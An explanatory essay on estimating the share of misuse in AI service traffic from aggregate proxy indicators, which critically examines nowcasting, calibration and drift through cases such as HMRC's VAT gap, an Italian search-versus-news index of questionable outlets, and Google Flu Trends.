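# Estimating the share of misuse in AI platform traffic from aggregate signals

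## What is being estimated, and what a proxy indicator is

Companies that run AI services, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, forbid certain uses, including fraud, malware, weapons design and sexual material involving children. Some people use the services for these things anyway. The share of misuse, which statisticians also call prevalence, is the fraction of a service's total traffic that is misuse. The company holds the conversations but cannot read them all. Everyone else has to work mostly from aggregate signals, which are totals, rates or distributions over many users that reveal no individual's content.

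Companies do publish figures, but many of these are counts without a denominator. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, for January to June 2026, but doesn't give the number of users or conversations behind them. OpenAI also alerted the authorities to possible violence more than 200 times in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that this figure also came without a number of users or conversations, or an earlier quarter for comparison. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company broke up between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose them because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical misuse. They are useful for learning what misuse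 looks like, but not for estimating how common it is.

### Numerator, unit and period

The share of misuse depends on whether accounts or messages are counted. On a hypothetical platform, a million active accounts together send 100 million messages a week. A thousand of the accounts belong to scammers, and those accounts send 2 million of the messages. The share of misuse is then 0.1% by account and 2% by message. Each scam account sends an average of 2,000 messages a week, against about 98 for every other account, so the scammers are presumably running scripts.

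The share of misuse is 0.1% of accounts and 2% of messages, but it varies with what is counted and over what period. If only one in ten of the scammers' messages relates to a scam, and the rest are debugging and small talk, then 0.2% of messages are harmful. If the scammers' scripts run for 200 messages at a time while an ordinary conversation lasts five, the scammers hold 10,000 of about 19.6 million conversations, or 0.05%. If the company bans all thousand scam accounts every Sunday and a thousand replacements sign up on Monday, scam accounts make up 0.1% of accounts in any one week, but 13,000 out of 1,012,000, or 1.3%, over a thirteen-week quarter. All of these figures describe the same platform and the same scammers, and the largest is forty times the smallest.

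OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives shares of both users and messages, although for distress and not misuse. It estimated that 0.07% of users active in a week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The share of users is larger here, unlike on the invented platform, because one message is enough to count a user for the week, while everything else that user types about recipes or homework adds to the total number of messages. For suicide, the shares were 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but dividing one by the other would be meaningless because the user figure counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

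Other units are even further from traffic. OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* (2026) summarises research led by the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, in which 58.7% of custom ChatGPT assistants broke OpenAI's rules. The unit is the assistant, so one that nobody opens counts as much as one with a million users. Social media companies often weight by audience instead. At Pinterest, prevalence means the share of user experiences that include exposure to forbidden content, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), so a post that a million people see counts a million times. This weighting makes sense for posts but less sense for a chatbot, where the only reader is usually the person who asked.

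### Rule-breaking, harm and intent

The numerator is also hard to define, because misuse can mean use that breaks the provider's rules or use that serves a harmful purpose, and the two only partly overlap. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids erotic chats and access from unsupported regions, at least some of which many people would consider harmless. Anthropic also says it will update the policy as it learns of risks it did not anticipate, which implies that some harmful uses occur before a rule forbids them. The company may also write different restrictions into contracts with certain government customers. The same act could therefore be a violation for one customer and permitted for another, and a policy revision can immediately change the share of misuse even if users' behavior stays the same.

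A message may also not show the sender's intent. A request to find a way into a particular server is legitimate security testing if the server's owner has agreed to it and an attack if not. Anthropic allows the first and bans the second, but the owner's agreement is made outside the chat. Similarly, OpenAI observes in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that people discuss violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways as well as dangerous ones. Even when evidence of intent exists, it may not be in any single message. OpenAI describes signals of risk that are spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. A reviewer who judges messages one at a time would miss some of what a reviewer of whole conversations would catch, so the choice of unit affects the numerator as well as the denominator.

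Anthropic says that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, so the rate at which safeguards block requests is not a direct measure of misuse. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic expected its filters to stop many legitimate biology questions when it released its model Fable 5, and accepted this because it judged the possible harm catastrophic. A block rate from that period would reflect the company's caution at least as much as its users' behavior.

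### Who could know

The provider is in the best position to estimate misuse, but its data are incomplete. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models, rather than their users, misbehaved in real ChatGPT traffic, but the same limits would apply to an estimate of user misuse. The main data came only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. The researchers excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, the coding tool Codex and all traffic from the API, which lets other software call the model directly. They say their rates best represent this filtered traffic. Scripted misuse of the kind in the invented example would plausibly come through the API, and people with something to hide have a reason to prefer Temporary Chats.

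Outsiders have much less information. OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses web traffic data to count unique visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which provides a rough denominator but no information about content. For the security company Knostic, Aharon examined 13,455 conversations that users had shared publicly. *99% of Publicly Shared AI Chats are Safe, New Study Finds* reports policy violations in 0.94% of them, or about 126 conversations. But people choose what to share, and those committing fraud are unlikely to publish their transcripts. The share in all traffic is therefore probably higher than 0.94%, though this sample can't confirm that or show how much higher.

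### Nowcasting

Economists have long faced a milder version of this problem. Gross domestic product, the value of everything a country produces, takes so much data and accounting to calculate that the official figure comes out well after the period it describes. Central banks do not want to wait, so they make a nowcast, which *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) defines as a prediction of the present, the very near future or the very recent past from data as they arrive.

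The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs a well-known nowcast, described in its *What Is GDPNow?* The model forecasts 13 components of American GDP from data already released on consumer spending, construction, trade, inventories and so on, then adds them up much as the government's statisticians will. It updates the estimate whenever new data appear. The estimate usually improves as the quarter goes on, but the bank warns that sizable errors remain possible up to the official release.

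Unlike an estimate of misuse, a nowcast can eventually be checked against an official figure. *Feasibility of nowcasting SDG indicators* (2022) lists two conditions for a nowcast: a long enough past series of the thing to be estimated, and related variables that are available sooner. An AI platform produces many timely variables, such as sign-ups, payment failures and messages per hour, but the past series of true misuse shares is missing, at least for outsiders.

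### Sampling, subtracting and fitting a proxy

The most direct way to measure the true share is to draw a random sample of the traffic, have someone judge each item, and report the fraction that is harmful. This requires no theory about users, but it is difficult when harmful items are rare. If 0.1% of messages are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about ten of them, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%, before any allowance for labellers' mistakes. Narrowing that interval takes many more labels, and human review is slow and expensive. Pinterest used to run such studies only infrequently for that reason. A company that measures its share may also not publish it. Pinterest keeps the absolute levels confidential for sensitive policies.

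Another way is to find two totals that ought to match and subtract one from the other. HMRC, the British tax authority, does this every year. Its *Measuring tax gaps 2026 edition* (2026) defines the tax gap as the difference between the tax that should in theory reach HMRC and the tax that does. For VAT, a tax on sales, HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026) applies the tax rates to national spending statistics and arrives at £182.8 billion for 2024–25. Subtracting receipts of £170.7 billion gives a gap of £12.1 billion, or 6.6%, without the need for a sample of dishonest traders.

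The weakness is that the gap is a small difference between two very large numbers. A 1% error in the theoretical total shifts the gap by £1.8 billion, or 15%. For 2022–23, VATupdate (2024) reported an official estimate of £8.1 billion, or 4.9%, while HMRC's 2026 table gives £16.0 billion, or about 9.3%, for the same year. Better data and methods nearly doubled the estimate after the year was over, with no change in what traders had actually paid or evaded. HMRC also acknowledges that the method offers limited information on why the gap changes from year to year.

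An AI platform has no obvious pair of totals like this, since nobody knows how many messages to expect from honest users. The Italian researchers who compared news searches with press coverage did subtract one from the other, but they used the difference as a proxy for questionable news, not as an estimate of how much there was.

A proxy indicator is a measurable quantity that stands in for one that nobody can measure directly or in time. Outsiders want proxies for fairly plain reasons. The provider has the content, privacy limits how much of it anyone should read, and labels arrive late if they arrive at all, whereas a count of sign-ups or complaints may be available every week. In its simplest form the model is a straight line:

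share(t) = a + b·x(t) + error(t)

Here t is the week and x(t) is the indicator in that week. On the invented platform, let x be the percentage of new accounts that sign up with a throwaway email address. We find a and b by calibration, which means fitting the line over a period when both x and the true share are available. Suppose the company labels messages for a few months and finds that misuse averages 1.6% of messages in weeks when x is 4%, and 2.4% in weeks when x is 8%. Misuse is 0.8 points higher when x is 4 points higher, so b is 0.2 and a is 0.8. Later, when there are no labels, the estimate for a week with x at 6% is 2.0%.

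The constant a is the misuse that the line predicts when there are no throwaway addresses, from scammers who use ordinary ones. The error term covers everything else that moves the share, and the scatter around the line in the labelled weeks shows how large it tends to be. If the line typically missed by 0.3 points, an estimate of 2.0% should be read as around 1.4% to 2.6%. Fitting the line also requires x to have varied during the labelled weeks. If x had stayed at 6% throughout, any line through the average share at that value would fit equally well, and the data could not be used to estimate b.

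Not every indicator is good enough. At Pinterest, for example, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, even though user complaints seem like a natural choice.

### When the relation changes

Even a good fit covers only the past. Applying it to later data requires assuming that something stayed the same, and Wu and Resnick (2024) show in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* that the choice of assumption matters a great deal. They had crowdworkers label comments on news topics from August 2021, used the labels to calibrate an automatic toxicity scorer, and then used the scores to estimate the share of toxic comments week by week through 2022. They estimated the share at 12.93% on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit, but each week had a range of estimates, depending on the assumption.

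An invented example shows why. In the labelled month, 10% of comments are toxic, and the scorer flags 80% of the toxic ones and 10% of the rest, or 17% overall. Some months later it flags 24%. If it still flags the same fractions of toxic and harmless comments, the toxic share must have risen to 20%. If instead flagged and unflagged comments are each as likely to be toxic as before, the share has risen only to 13%. Each assumption gives a straight line relating the toxic share to the flagged share, with a slope of about 1.4 for the first and 0.45 for the second. Both lines pass through the labelled month's point, so that month's labels can't be used to choose between them. Wu and Resnick connect the steeper line to cases where the label comes before the words, as when a buyer who already likes a product writes a review. A scammer's purpose also comes before the prompt, so the steeper line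 seems the better guess for misuse, as long as scammers keep writing the way they did.

They may not, and the relation can also change for reasons unrelated to them. Drift is a change in the relation between proxy and share that nobody intended. Suppose a phone maker starts offering its customers disposable addresses for privacy. Honest people sign up with them, x rises from 6% to 10%, and the line gives an estimate of 2.8% although misuse is still at 2%. The labels can drift too. OpenAI warned that its percentages for distress might change materially as it refined its definitions and methods, apart from any change in its users.

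Adaptation means that people change their behaviour because someone watches the indicator or acts on it. Suppose the company begins to reject throwaway addresses and the scammers buy old accounts with respectable ones. Then x falls to 3% and the line gives 1.4%, while misuse again stays at 2%. There is good reason to expect this on AI platforms. Anthropic reports that sophisticated threat actors continuously test its safeguards and try to get around them, and its rules ban using multiple accounts to avoid detection.

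Drift can bias an estimate in either direction, and a fresh batch of labels will usually correct it until something else shifts. Adaptation mostly biases the estimate downward, because people who adapt are trying to look like ordinary users. Fresh labels give a new a and b, but once the company acts on the new line, the scammers have a reason to adapt again. After enough rounds, b may be close to zero, and x will then carry little or no information about misuse. The platform cannot tell from a chart of x alone whether misuse has really fallen, because x would also fall to 3% if a third of the scamming had stopped.

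## Italian news, 2019–2020: the gap between searches and coverage

In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, most Italian news about the coronavirus came from ordinary newspapers, agencies and broadcasters, but some came from outlets that fact-checkers considered unreliable. In *Assessing disinformation through the dynamics of supply and demand*, Gravino, Prevedello and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate the unreliable outlets' share of the news from the total volumes of searches and news. They also had a list of these outlets, so they could compare the estimate with the actual share. Nature Human Behaviour accepted a revised version in 2022, after eight months of exchanges reproduced in its *Peer Review Information*. The study used past data, from December 2019 to August 2020, so no outlet could have changed its behaviour to evade the estimate.

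### Searches, articles and a list of outlets

Readership is a poor measure of what people want to know, because nobody can read an article that doesn't exist. People can still search for the topic, so the researchers measured demand with Google Trends. It reports each day's searches for a term as a whole-number percentage of the busiest day in the period, so 50 means half as many searches as at the peak. Google doesn't disclose the actual number of searches. When a referee asked for evidence that searches reflect demand for news, the researchers cited earlier work on why people search and added no test of their own. People's reasons for searching can also change over time, which was a problem for Google Flu Trends.

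To measure the supply of news, the researchers used a database provided by AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, with almost seven million items from 554 outlets, including newspapers, news agencies, television, radio sites and scientific sources. For each day, they calculated the fraction of items that mentioned a topic.

The labels came from Italian fact-checking organisations, which list outlets that imitate real newspapers, promote conspiracy theories or invent stories for clicks. These questionable outlets produced about 135,000 of the items, or 2%. Their share of coronavirus news was probably higher. AGCOM's *Pubblicato il secondo numero dell'Osservatorio sulla disinformazione online* (2020) put it at 5% to 6% in April 2020, although that figure covers only online news.

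### How quickly outlets follow searches

The researchers modelled the coverage of a topic as a sum of recent coverage and recent searches:

N(t) = Σᵢ [αᵢ·N(t−i) + βᵢ·S(t−i)] + β₀·S(t)

Here N(t) is the topic's share of the news on day t, S(t) is the search index on that day, and the sum runs over the previous few days. The model includes the same day's searches because searches tended to come before news coverage. For four of the six topics examined, past searches helped predict news more clearly than past news helped predict searches. This comparison, called a Granger test, shows only that one series helps predict another, not that one causes the other.

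For the coronavirus, one previous day was enough. With the coefficients fitted to all outlets, the model is:

N(t) = 0.860·N(t−1) + 0.460·S(t) − 0.248·S(t−1)

The two search terms can be rewritten as 0.212·S(t) + 0.248·[S(t) − S(t−1)], which explains the negative coefficient. Coverage rises with the level of searches, and rises further on days when searches are increasing.

The model accounts for over 99% of the variation in coronavirus coverage, but the previous day's coverage alone accounts for nearly as much. When the fit counted only articles with at least three mentions, R², the fraction of variation that a model accounts for, was 0.996, compared with 0.991 from multiplying the previous day's coverage by a constant. Adding searches made a larger difference for the PlayStation, raising R² from 0.29 to 0.54.

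The researchers use the term inertia for α₁, the coefficient on the previous day's coverage. It was 0.860 for all outlets and 0.758 for the questionable ones. If searches stopped, coverage would halve in about 4.6 days for all outlets and 2.5 days for questionable ones. If searches instead jumped to a new level and stayed there, which is more realistic, the fitted coefficients imply that after a week all outlets together would have moved 76% of the way to their new level of coverage, and questionable outlets 90%. With lower inertia, questionable outlets depend less on what they published the day before and adjust sooner to what people are searching for.

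Gravino and colleagues suggest that professional journalists influence one another and take time to agree that a topic matters, while small, unorganised publishers can write about whatever is popular. They call this speculation. A referee doubted that community size explained the difference, and wondered whether it had more to do with questionable stories being designed to spread on social media.

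Another referee made the more damaging objection that questionable outlets might have lower inertia only because most of them are websites, which may react faster than newspapers, while the full database also contains print and broadcast news. The researchers fitted the model to online outlets separately and found about the same inertia as for all outlets together, and significantly more than for the questionable ones. The referee accepted the test, which rules out the simplest version of the objection but not an effect of outlet size. A small reputable website with two writers might also follow searches closely, and the comparison group included large online newsrooms.

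Counting noise could also explain a little of the difference. The series for questionable outlets contains far fewer articles, so it varies more by chance from day to day, and noise in yesterday's figure usually biases that figure's coefficient towards zero. The researchers resampled the articles 100,000 times and found the difference in inertia statistically significant, but resampling doesn't remove this bias.

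### When the model stops fitting

If questionable outlets behave differently from the rest, then a surge in their output might make total coverage harder to predict. The researchers fitted the model separately to each 14-day window and calculated a local modelling error:

E(t) = (1 − R²(t))·⟨N⟩(t)

The formula for E uses no labels. It multiplies 1 − R², the share of the variation that the model doesn't explain, by ⟨N⟩(t), the average volume of coronavirus news in the window. For example, if the coronavirus takes up 30% of the news and R² is 0.95, E is 0.015. If R² falls to 0.80 at the same volume, E rises to 0.06.

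E had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the questionable outlets' share of coronavirus news. A rank correlation compares the order of the days on two measures, and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. If the data are roughly bell-shaped and you pick two days at random, the day with the higher E will also have the higher questionable share about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

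The researchers say this supports the idea that questionable outlets disturb the normal relation between searches and news. That seems doubtful because these outlets were so small. If they published one in twenty coronavirus items and their output rose by a fifth in a day, total coverage would rise by 1%. It seems more likely that the same events, such as a sudden government decree, made coverage hard to predict and also attracted questionable outlets. E would still work as a proxy in that case, but only as long as the events that made coverage hard to predict also attracted those outlets.

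E also has practical weaknesses. R² falls when coverage is steady, because there is little variation to account for, so E can rise in a quiet fortnight. The window is centred on day t, so calculating E for any day requires about a week of later data. The correlation rests on 217 daily values, but neighbouring windows share 13 of their 14 days, and only about fifteen windows fit into the period without overlapping. With fifteen independent observations, a rank correlation of 0.47 would miss the usual 5% threshold for significance. Counting only non-overlapping windows is strict, but the published p-value, far below 0.001, is much too low because it treats the days as independent.

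### The mix of topics and the mechanism of unmet demand

The other indicator ignores how much coronavirus news there was and compares what it was about with what people wanted to know. Google Trends lists the terms that people most often add to a search, and after merging duplicates the researchers kept 17 of them, including words for symptoms, deaths, infections and data, and the names of several regions. Each day then has a vector of 17 search volumes, **S**(t), and a vector of 17 news values, **N**(t), which are the fractions of coronavirus articles that mention each term. The indicator K is the cosine distance between the two:

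K(t) = 1 − **S**(t)·**N**(t) / (|**S**(t)| |**N**(t)|)

It is 0 when the two vectors have the same proportions and 1 when they have nothing in common.

An invented example with three search terms shows how K is calculated. On the first day, searches for infections, symptoms and the daily bulletin are 40, 20 and 40, and the news values for the same terms are 60, 30 and 10. The product of the two vectors is 40·60 + 20·30 + 40·10 = 3,400. Their lengths are 60 and about 67.8, so K is 1 − 3,400/(60 × 67.8), or about 0.16. The next day, searches shift towards the bulletin, to 20, 20 and 60. If the news values stay the same, K rises to about 0.47. Multiplying all the searches by ten would leave K unchanged, so it can be calculated even though Google doesn't publish absolute search numbers.

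K had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the questionable share, which by the same rough conversion orders about 70% of pairs of days correctly. Questionable outlets also matched searches better than the press as a whole, with a cosine distance about 15% smaller on a typical day. The researchers conclude that questionable outlets thrive by covering subjects that people want to know about and ordinary outlets don't cover enough.

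Their blog post *Is misinformation triggered by unmet demand in the news market?* gives the example of the coronavirus bulletin, the official daily update. Among the terms, it ranked second in searches but only 14th in the news, and 11th in news from questionable outlets. The example also suggests a problem with matching words. A newspaper that prints the day's case numbers under a headline about "data" has met the demand for the bulletin, but a count of the word "bulletin" will miss the article. K probably measures differences in vocabulary as well as subject. Calibration would correct for this if the vocabulary stayed constant, but there would be drift if the press or the public began to use different words.

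The blog post also suggests that the mismatch triggered boosts in the output of questionable outlets. However, the correlation is with their share of coverage, which can rise even when their output falls. AGCOM's *Pubblicato il terzo numero dell'Osservatorio sulla disinformazione online* (2020) describes this happening after the spring lockdown. Questionable outlets were writing less about the coronavirus, but ordinary outlets had cut their coverage faster, so the questionable share of coronavirus news grew. The slower decline also fits poorly with questionable outlets having lower inertia, since outlets that follow searches more quickly should drop a fading topic sooner.

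Unmet demand may still be part of the explanation. If ordinary outlets stopped covering the subject while people kept searching for it, the outlets that stayed would serve a larger part of the audience. This explanation depends on ordinary outlets leaving rather than questionable ones increasing their coverage. The distinction matters a good deal for preventing questionable news, but hardly at all for estimating the share.

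### From two indicators to a percentage

E and K rank the days, but neither gives a percentage. To get one, the researchers combined them into an index, b·E(t) + c·K(t), and calibrated b and c to fit the questionable share from 29 January to 20 March 2020, about the first quarter of the series. They then kept b and c fixed and compared the index with the actual share from 21 March onwards.

The main result is a reduced chi-squared of 0.945. This statistic divides the average squared error in the later period by the average squared error in the calibration period, so a value near 1 means that the errors stayed about the same size. However, the paper's methods section gives 0.945 as the p-value of the test instead. With the 51 degrees of freedom that the paper reports, a ratio of 0.945 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.59, and a p-value of 0.945 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.7. The paper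 also describes 51 as the number of days in the later period, but that period, 21 March to 31 August, lasts 164 days, while the calibration period lasts about 51. These discrepancies don't reverse the finding, because the errors didn't grow on either reading of 0.945.

The index's errors could be stable but still large. Suppose the questionable share usually stays within one percentage point of 5%, both before and after 20 March. A forecaster who ignores searches and news and predicts 5% every day will make errors of the same size in both periods and get a reduced chi-squared near 1. The statistic shows that the index did not break down in the spring of 2020, but testing whether the index is worth computing would require comparing its errors with those of the constant 5% forecast.

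The later data also influenced the choice of indicators. The researchers adopted E and K after finding that both correlated with the questionable share over the whole series, including the months they then used for validation. They estimated the coefficients b and c from the early data alone.

The index depends partly on fact-checkers' labels, although Gravino and colleagues describe it as independent of them. The daily values of E and K do not use the labels, but b and c come from them, and the index has no scale without b and c. A user in another country would need several weeks of labelled news to start, and more labels from time to time to check whether the relation had drifted.

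When whole outlets are labelled, a simpler method is to count the articles from the listed outlets and divide by the total. AGCOM did this during the pandemic. Its press release of 28 April 2020 covered the week ending 19 April, a delay of nine days. The combined index needs about a week for E alone, so it would have saved very little time. The index would be more useful if questionable outlets appeared faster than fact-checkers could list them, but then the calibration labels would be missing those outlets too.

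The journal's editors asked the researchers to repeat the main findings on at least one other topic. They couldn't do this properly because questionable outlets had published too little about anything but the coronavirus. Instead, they combined the coronavirus, the regional elections, the PlayStation and Pope Francis into one artificial topic and calculated K from those four terms. K's rank correlation with the questionable share was 0.44. They left out E because the coronavirus dominated the mixture, so the result would have been nearly the same as before. That dominance also weakens the test of K, because the mix of the four terms depends mostly on how much attention the pandemic was getting.

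### Questionable outlets and false articles

The first version of the paper called its target "fake news", but one referee pointed out that the labels applied to outlets, not articles, and that a listed outlet may publish plenty of accurate news. If listed outlets produce 5% of coronavirus news and 40% of their articles are false, their false articles make up 2% of all coronavirus news. If 80% are false, the figure rises to 4%, but the share that the index estimates is still 5%. The index also excludes false articles in ordinary newspapers.

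The referee also asked why anyone should trust the list. The researchers had written that AGCOM vetted it, but they explained in their reply that AGCOM had merged the lists of several fact-checking organisations and confirmed that international bodies recognised those organisations, without checking the outlets or their articles. The editors then asked for evidence that the articles were false or, failing that, a plainer account of what the study measured. There were too many articles to label one by one, so the researchers changed the wording. By the time Nature Human Behaviour accepted the paper, "questionable sources production" had replaced "disinformation" in the title.

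That wording is accurate. The editors once asked for the paper to describe exposure to unreliable websites, which would have been another mistake, because the database contains what outlets published, not what anyone read.

### Facebook and Twitter

*News ecosystem dynamics* (Gravino, Prevedello and Brugnoli, 2024) extended the work to social media. It covered the same country and nine months, but used 14 search terms on separate subjects, including football, the weather, the lottery and the Sanremo song festival. Supply was now the number of posts by 411 outlets on Facebook and Twitter, and the study added diffusion, the number of times users shared those posts. Fact-checkers had listed 81 of the outlets as non-trustworthy.

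In the paper's counts, the proportion attributed to non-trustworthy outlets depends on the unit. These outlets were 20% of all outlets. On Facebook, they wrote 7.4% of the posts and received 8.5% of the shares, so the choice between counting posts and counting shares made little difference. On Twitter, they wrote 7.7% of the tweets but received 25% of the retweets, because their tweets averaged about 19 retweets each, compared with 5 for the other outlets. An index calibrated on tweets would therefore underestimate their proportion of retweets by a factor of about three.

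This time the researchers measured the gap by correlating the daily vectors of searches, posts and shares with each other. A high correlation means that two mixes of topics are similar, so if gaps favour non-trustworthy outlets, the similarity should fall as their share rises. The rank correlations with their share mostly agree:

| Similarity between | Share of Facebook posts | Share of tweets | Share of Facebook shares | Share of retweets |
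|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches and posts | −0.32 | −0.57 | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Posts and sharing | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.31 | 0.08 (not significant) | −0.22 |
| Searches and sharing | −0.41 | −0.57 | −0.41 | −0.42 |

Ten of the twelve results are significant, ranging from −0.22 to −0.57. The two exceptions compare posts with sharing on Facebook. All eight results that involve searches are significant, which supports the idea that the information comes from the gap between searches and coverage. The result for tweets is about as strong as the original 0.58 for K, and the others are weaker.

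According to the abstract, the researchers proved a significant linear relation between the gap and the share of disinformation, but a rank correlation can't show that a relation is linear. If the gap is 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four days and the share is 5%, 6%, 7% and 40%, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, although no straight line comes close to all four points. A nowcast needs such a line to convert the gap into a share, so the table can support a warning that today's share is probably higher than yesterday's, but not an estimate of whether it is 8% or 20%. Unlike the earlier paper, this one doesn't test a fitted estimate on later data.

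The new study also complicates the claim that searches come first. On Facebook, searches helped to predict posts more often than posts helped to predict searches, but the opposite was true on Twitter. A proxy that assumes outlets follow searches might therefore need a different model for each platform.

### Tests in other countries

The closest test by another group covers Covid-19 vaccines in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. In *How to Detect Information Voids Using Longitudinal Data from Social Media*, Scalco, Gesualdo and colleagues (2026) measured a gap in volume rather than in the mix of topics. For each vaccine, they divided each day's supply and demand by their respective averages over the period, then subtracted demand from supply. If supply is 1.5 times its average and demand is 4 times its average, the result is −2.5. They called unusually low values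 information voids. A void can therefore occur even when supply is above average, if demand has risen much more.

They then looked at how NewsGuard, a company that scores the reliability of news sites, had rated the sites linked in posts. On Twitter, sites in the lowest category accounted for about 22% of rated posts on ordinary days and 27% during voids. On Facebook the figures were 5.5% and 6.1%. Both differences are in the direction the Italian work predicts, and they come from different labels and a different period. But the Facebook difference is so small that knowing a void had opened would give almost no reason to revise an estimate of the share of low-rated sites. Scalco and colleagues don't claim that voids cause misinformation.

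*Measuring the Gap Between Media Coverage and Public Information Demand* (2026) compares news and searches during the conflict in Lebanon. Conflict made up 94.9% of coverage but 36.9% of searches, while the economy made up 0.4% of coverage and 24.6% of searches. Living conditions and emigration accounted for the rest. Putting the four categories into the formula for K gives about 0.28. That number can't be converted into a share of questionable news because the Italian values of b and c are specific to 17 Italian search terms and an Italian list of outlets, and Lebanon would need its own labels.

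### Use as an early warning

The researchers hoped that editors, fact-checkers and regulators would use the index to spot vulnerable topics almost in real time. First Draft's *Data deficits* also argued for monitoring the demand for and supply of information in real time, but it measured supply by counting 9,722 fact checks from the first half of 2020 instead of the whole press. No newsroom or regulator seems to have used the Italian index regularly. The closest example is a page where Sony CSL, the laboratory where the index originated, offered a daily index of coronavirus searches alongside AGCOM's monitoring reports, but that index covers only demand.

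Regular use could make the calibration less reliable even if no questionable outlet tried to evade it. Gravino and colleagues recommend that ordinary outlets respond to a warning by covering what people are searching for. This would lower K, because K measures the mismatch between coverage and searches. If unmet demand increases questionable outlets' share, that share should fall too, and the calibration might hold. But if K and the share had moved together only because both responded to the course of the epidemic, newsrooms could lower K without affecting questionable outlets, and the index would then indicate a drop in their share that hadn't happened.

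## Google Flu Trends: a proxy that failed with no adversary

The Italian researchers tested their index only on past data. Google Flu Trends, an earlier attempt to estimate a share from searches, ran live from November 2008 to August 2015. Anyone could compare its estimates with the official figures published a week or two later. Nobody had much to gain from distorting the estimates, but they were badly wrong twice, once too low and once too high.

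The official figures come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. Each week, a network of doctors' practices and clinics reports how many patients it saw and how many had an influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. Google tried to estimate the share of patients who had such an illness. This differs from the share of the population with flu, because many sick people stay at home and some patients with these symptoms have another infection.

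### Choosing 45 searches out of 50 million

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, took the 50 million most common searches in the United States and calculated each one's weekly fraction of all searches in the same place. They then tested each search alone as a predictor of the CDC's percentage in each of nine regions, which meant fitting 450 million models. The program had no information about which searches concerned flu. It ranked searches by how well their predictions correlated with CDC figures left out of the fit, and a search had to predict well in all nine regions to rank highly.

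The researchers added up the highest-ranked searches and kept the top 45, because that number gave the best fit. All 45 concerned flu, its complications and remedies, or related illnesses. Of the next 55, 19 had nothing to do with flu, including some about high school basketball. The fit dropped steeply when the researchers added the 81st search, "oscar nominations".

The final model has a single predictor:

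logit(P) = β₀ + β₁·logit(Q) + ε

Here P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the 45 searches' share of all searches, and logit(P) is the natural logarithm of P/(1−P). When both shares are small and β₁ is 1, doubling the flu searches roughly doubles the estimate, whether the extra searches come from sick people or worried ones.

The researchers fitted the model to 128 weeks of data between 2003 and 2007. Over 42 later weeks, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. The model was also faster than the CDC, which had to wait for clinics to report their counts, while Google could total its searches within about a day. On 3 March 2008, for example, the model's estimates for the Mid-Atlantic states already showed that flu had peaked in the eighth week of the year, which CDC data later confirmed.

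### The missed wave of 2009

In April 2009 a new strain of flu, H1N1 (swine flu), began spreading in the United States. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) measured the size of each epidemic by adding up the percentage points by which the share of visits for flu-like illness exceeded, each week, the level expected without an epidemic. For the spring wave, the total was 10.3 in the CDC's data and 0.3 in Google's estimates. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate peaked at 1.4%. This comparison is a little unfair because Google's estimate covered the whole state.

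*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a paper by a team from Google and the CDC, found that people were searching differently. Searches for flu complications, such as pneumonia and bronchitis, had made up 42% of the model's search volume, but people now made fewer of them than the number of doctor visits implied. Searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the CDC's figures. The CDC's percentage may also have risen partly because worried people with mild symptoms were quicker to see a doctor.

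Google introduced a new model in September 2009 that used about 160 searches. The word "flu" appeared in 72% of them, up from 14% in the old model. The new model put the spring total at 9.7, close to the CDC's 10.3, but Google had used the spring data to build it. For the autumn wave, which came mostly after the fitting period, the model's total was 43.8, compared with the CDC's 59.2.

### Two years of overestimates

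The next large error was in the other direction. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, count 100 weeks out of 108 in which Google's estimate was higher than the CDC's, between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013. (Those dates span 107 weekly figures, so the count may be off by one.)

*Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, reports that the largest error came in the week starting 13 January 2013, when Google estimated 10.56% and the CDC reported 4.52%, a ratio of 2.3. The CDC's figure had peaked three weeks earlier at 6.1%, so the ratio of the two peaks was only 1.7. Over the whole season, Olson and colleagues' measure of epidemic size was 73.2 for Google and 27.3 for the CDC, a ratio of 2.7.

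The estimates had already been too high the winter before, but the errors looked small because flu was mild that year. In the first week of 2012, Google estimated 2.86% and the CDC reported 1.74%. Google's estimate was only 1.1 percentage points above the CDC's figure, but that made it almost two-thirds too high.

Google's estimates correlated closely with the CDC's figures even when they got the size of an epidemic wrong. In the autumn of 2009, they accounted for 98% of the variation in the CDC's figures but missed a quarter of the epidemic. In 2012–13, they accounted for 90% but put the epidemic at nearly three times its size. This can happen because doubling every estimate leaves the correlation unchanged. Olson and colleagues therefore recommend also checking estimates of when an epidemic starts and peaks and how large it is in total.

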